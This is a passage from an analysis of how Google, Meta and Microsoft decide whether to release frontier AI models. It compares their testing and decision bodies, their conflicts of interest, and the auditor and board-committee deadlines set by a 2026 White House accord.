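On paper, this arrangement has more people review a model before release than Microsoft's does. But Google listed the three bodies as examples, joined by "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell whether one council could approve a model that another had doubts about. Legg and Ibrahim were also senior figures in the laboratory that built the models, a conflict of interest much like the one on the executive council that once settled Google's hardest AI Principles cases.

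Google's former Responsible Innovation team has no part in these decisions, since the company split it up four months before the framework appeared. King is the closest link to responsible AI because her work covered both that and frontier risk. Her council also checked projects against the AI Principles, so the same people could in theory consider both unfair products and dangerous models.

The Google staff who test for weapons risks were due to move to global affairs, the company's lobbying division, in 2026. If they kept that work after the move, some of the councils' most important evidence now comes from that division.

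### Meta's framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and defined its risk thresholds by the outcomes a model could bring about. Meta called a model "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and promised to stop developing any such model. A "high" model would help significantly with a scenario but would not make it possible by itself, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

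The word "uniquely" makes Meta's test hard to meet. A model that made an attack ten times easier might not count as critical if a skilled group could already carry out the attack another way. Meta's approach does keep attention on real disasters, since a high score on a chemistry exam alone would not stop a project.

In April 2026 Meta introduced a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, alongside its Muse Spark model. The new framework added loss of control to the risks covered by the previous one.

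Under Meta's 2025 framework, experts from inside and sometimes outside the company assessed the risk, and senior decision-makers reviewed their findings. Meta did not identify these people by name or job title. Meta Superintelligence Labs is responsible for the safety of its own models, so the main source of evidence is a division that has an interest in finishing them.

Mark Zuckerberg, who announced the delay to Muse, probably makes the most important decisions at Meta himself. Nothing about the delay suggests that anyone else could hold back a product against his wishes.

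The old Responsible AI team did not help write the framework as a group, because Meta had disbanded it fifteen months earlier. The framework also does not cover the team's main subject, fairness between groups of users.

### The three arrangements compared

| | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, central teams including the AI Red Team, and outside evaluators | Google staff, some of whom moved to global affairs in 2026, and outside testers | The division that builds the models, with outside evaluators |
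| Who recommends | Not published | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case | Experts who assess the risk |
| Who decides | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | One or more councils of senior staff (2025) | Senior decision-makers, not named (2025) |
| Part of the old responsible-AI office | Reviews changes to the rules; its Standard applies to every model | None; Google split up the team in January 2024 | None; Meta broke up the team in November 2023 |

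### The White House deadline

Google and Meta will soon have to add an outside auditor to these arrangements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

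The accord is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Its controls are to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent AI systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". An auditor who kept to these frontier risks would not check whether a model treats loan applicants fairly.

The September text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has agreed to do.

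By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The auditors will therefore start work a month before the companies are due to have minimum standards for them to audit against. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the dates, like the accord itself, are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps could become law later.

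Meta and the other companies already use outside evaluators to test their models, for example by trying to get instructions for a weapon out of them. An auditor should instead check the company's process, including whether staff ran the promised tests and whether the executives saw the results. A good auditor could establish which council made a decision at Google and who the "senior decision-makers" were at Meta. But the White House's list does not require anyone to publish such findings, since only the plan for technical controls has to be announced.

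The board committee may be a weaker check at Meta than elsewhere, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so decides who sits on the board. He also had an unusual influence on the accord, whose terms Meta has promised to meet. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. He then drafted it, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

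Neither Google nor Meta is known to have named its auditor by 6 December, three days after the White House announced the deadline. The requirement to form an internal safety team may change little at Google, which already has several. Meta could probably meet the requirement with the safety staff in Meta Superintelligence Labs, unless its auditor insists on a team outside that division.

Microsoft attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, so the December dates do not apply to Microsoft. Amazon did not sign either. Microsoft already does some of what the accord asks for. A committee of its board follows responsible AI, and its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. In the year to mid-2026, it worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in testing AI, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in grave dangers such as biological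 and cyber weapons. It also has agreements that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test its models.

Under its framework, however, Microsoft relies on internal auditors to audit its frontier controls. They work independently of the product groups but are Microsoft employees. An external auditor could ask who wrote the recommendation on MAI-Thinking-1 and who accepted it. Google and Meta have promised to let an outsider ask such questions, but Microsoft has so far made no equivalent promise in its framework.
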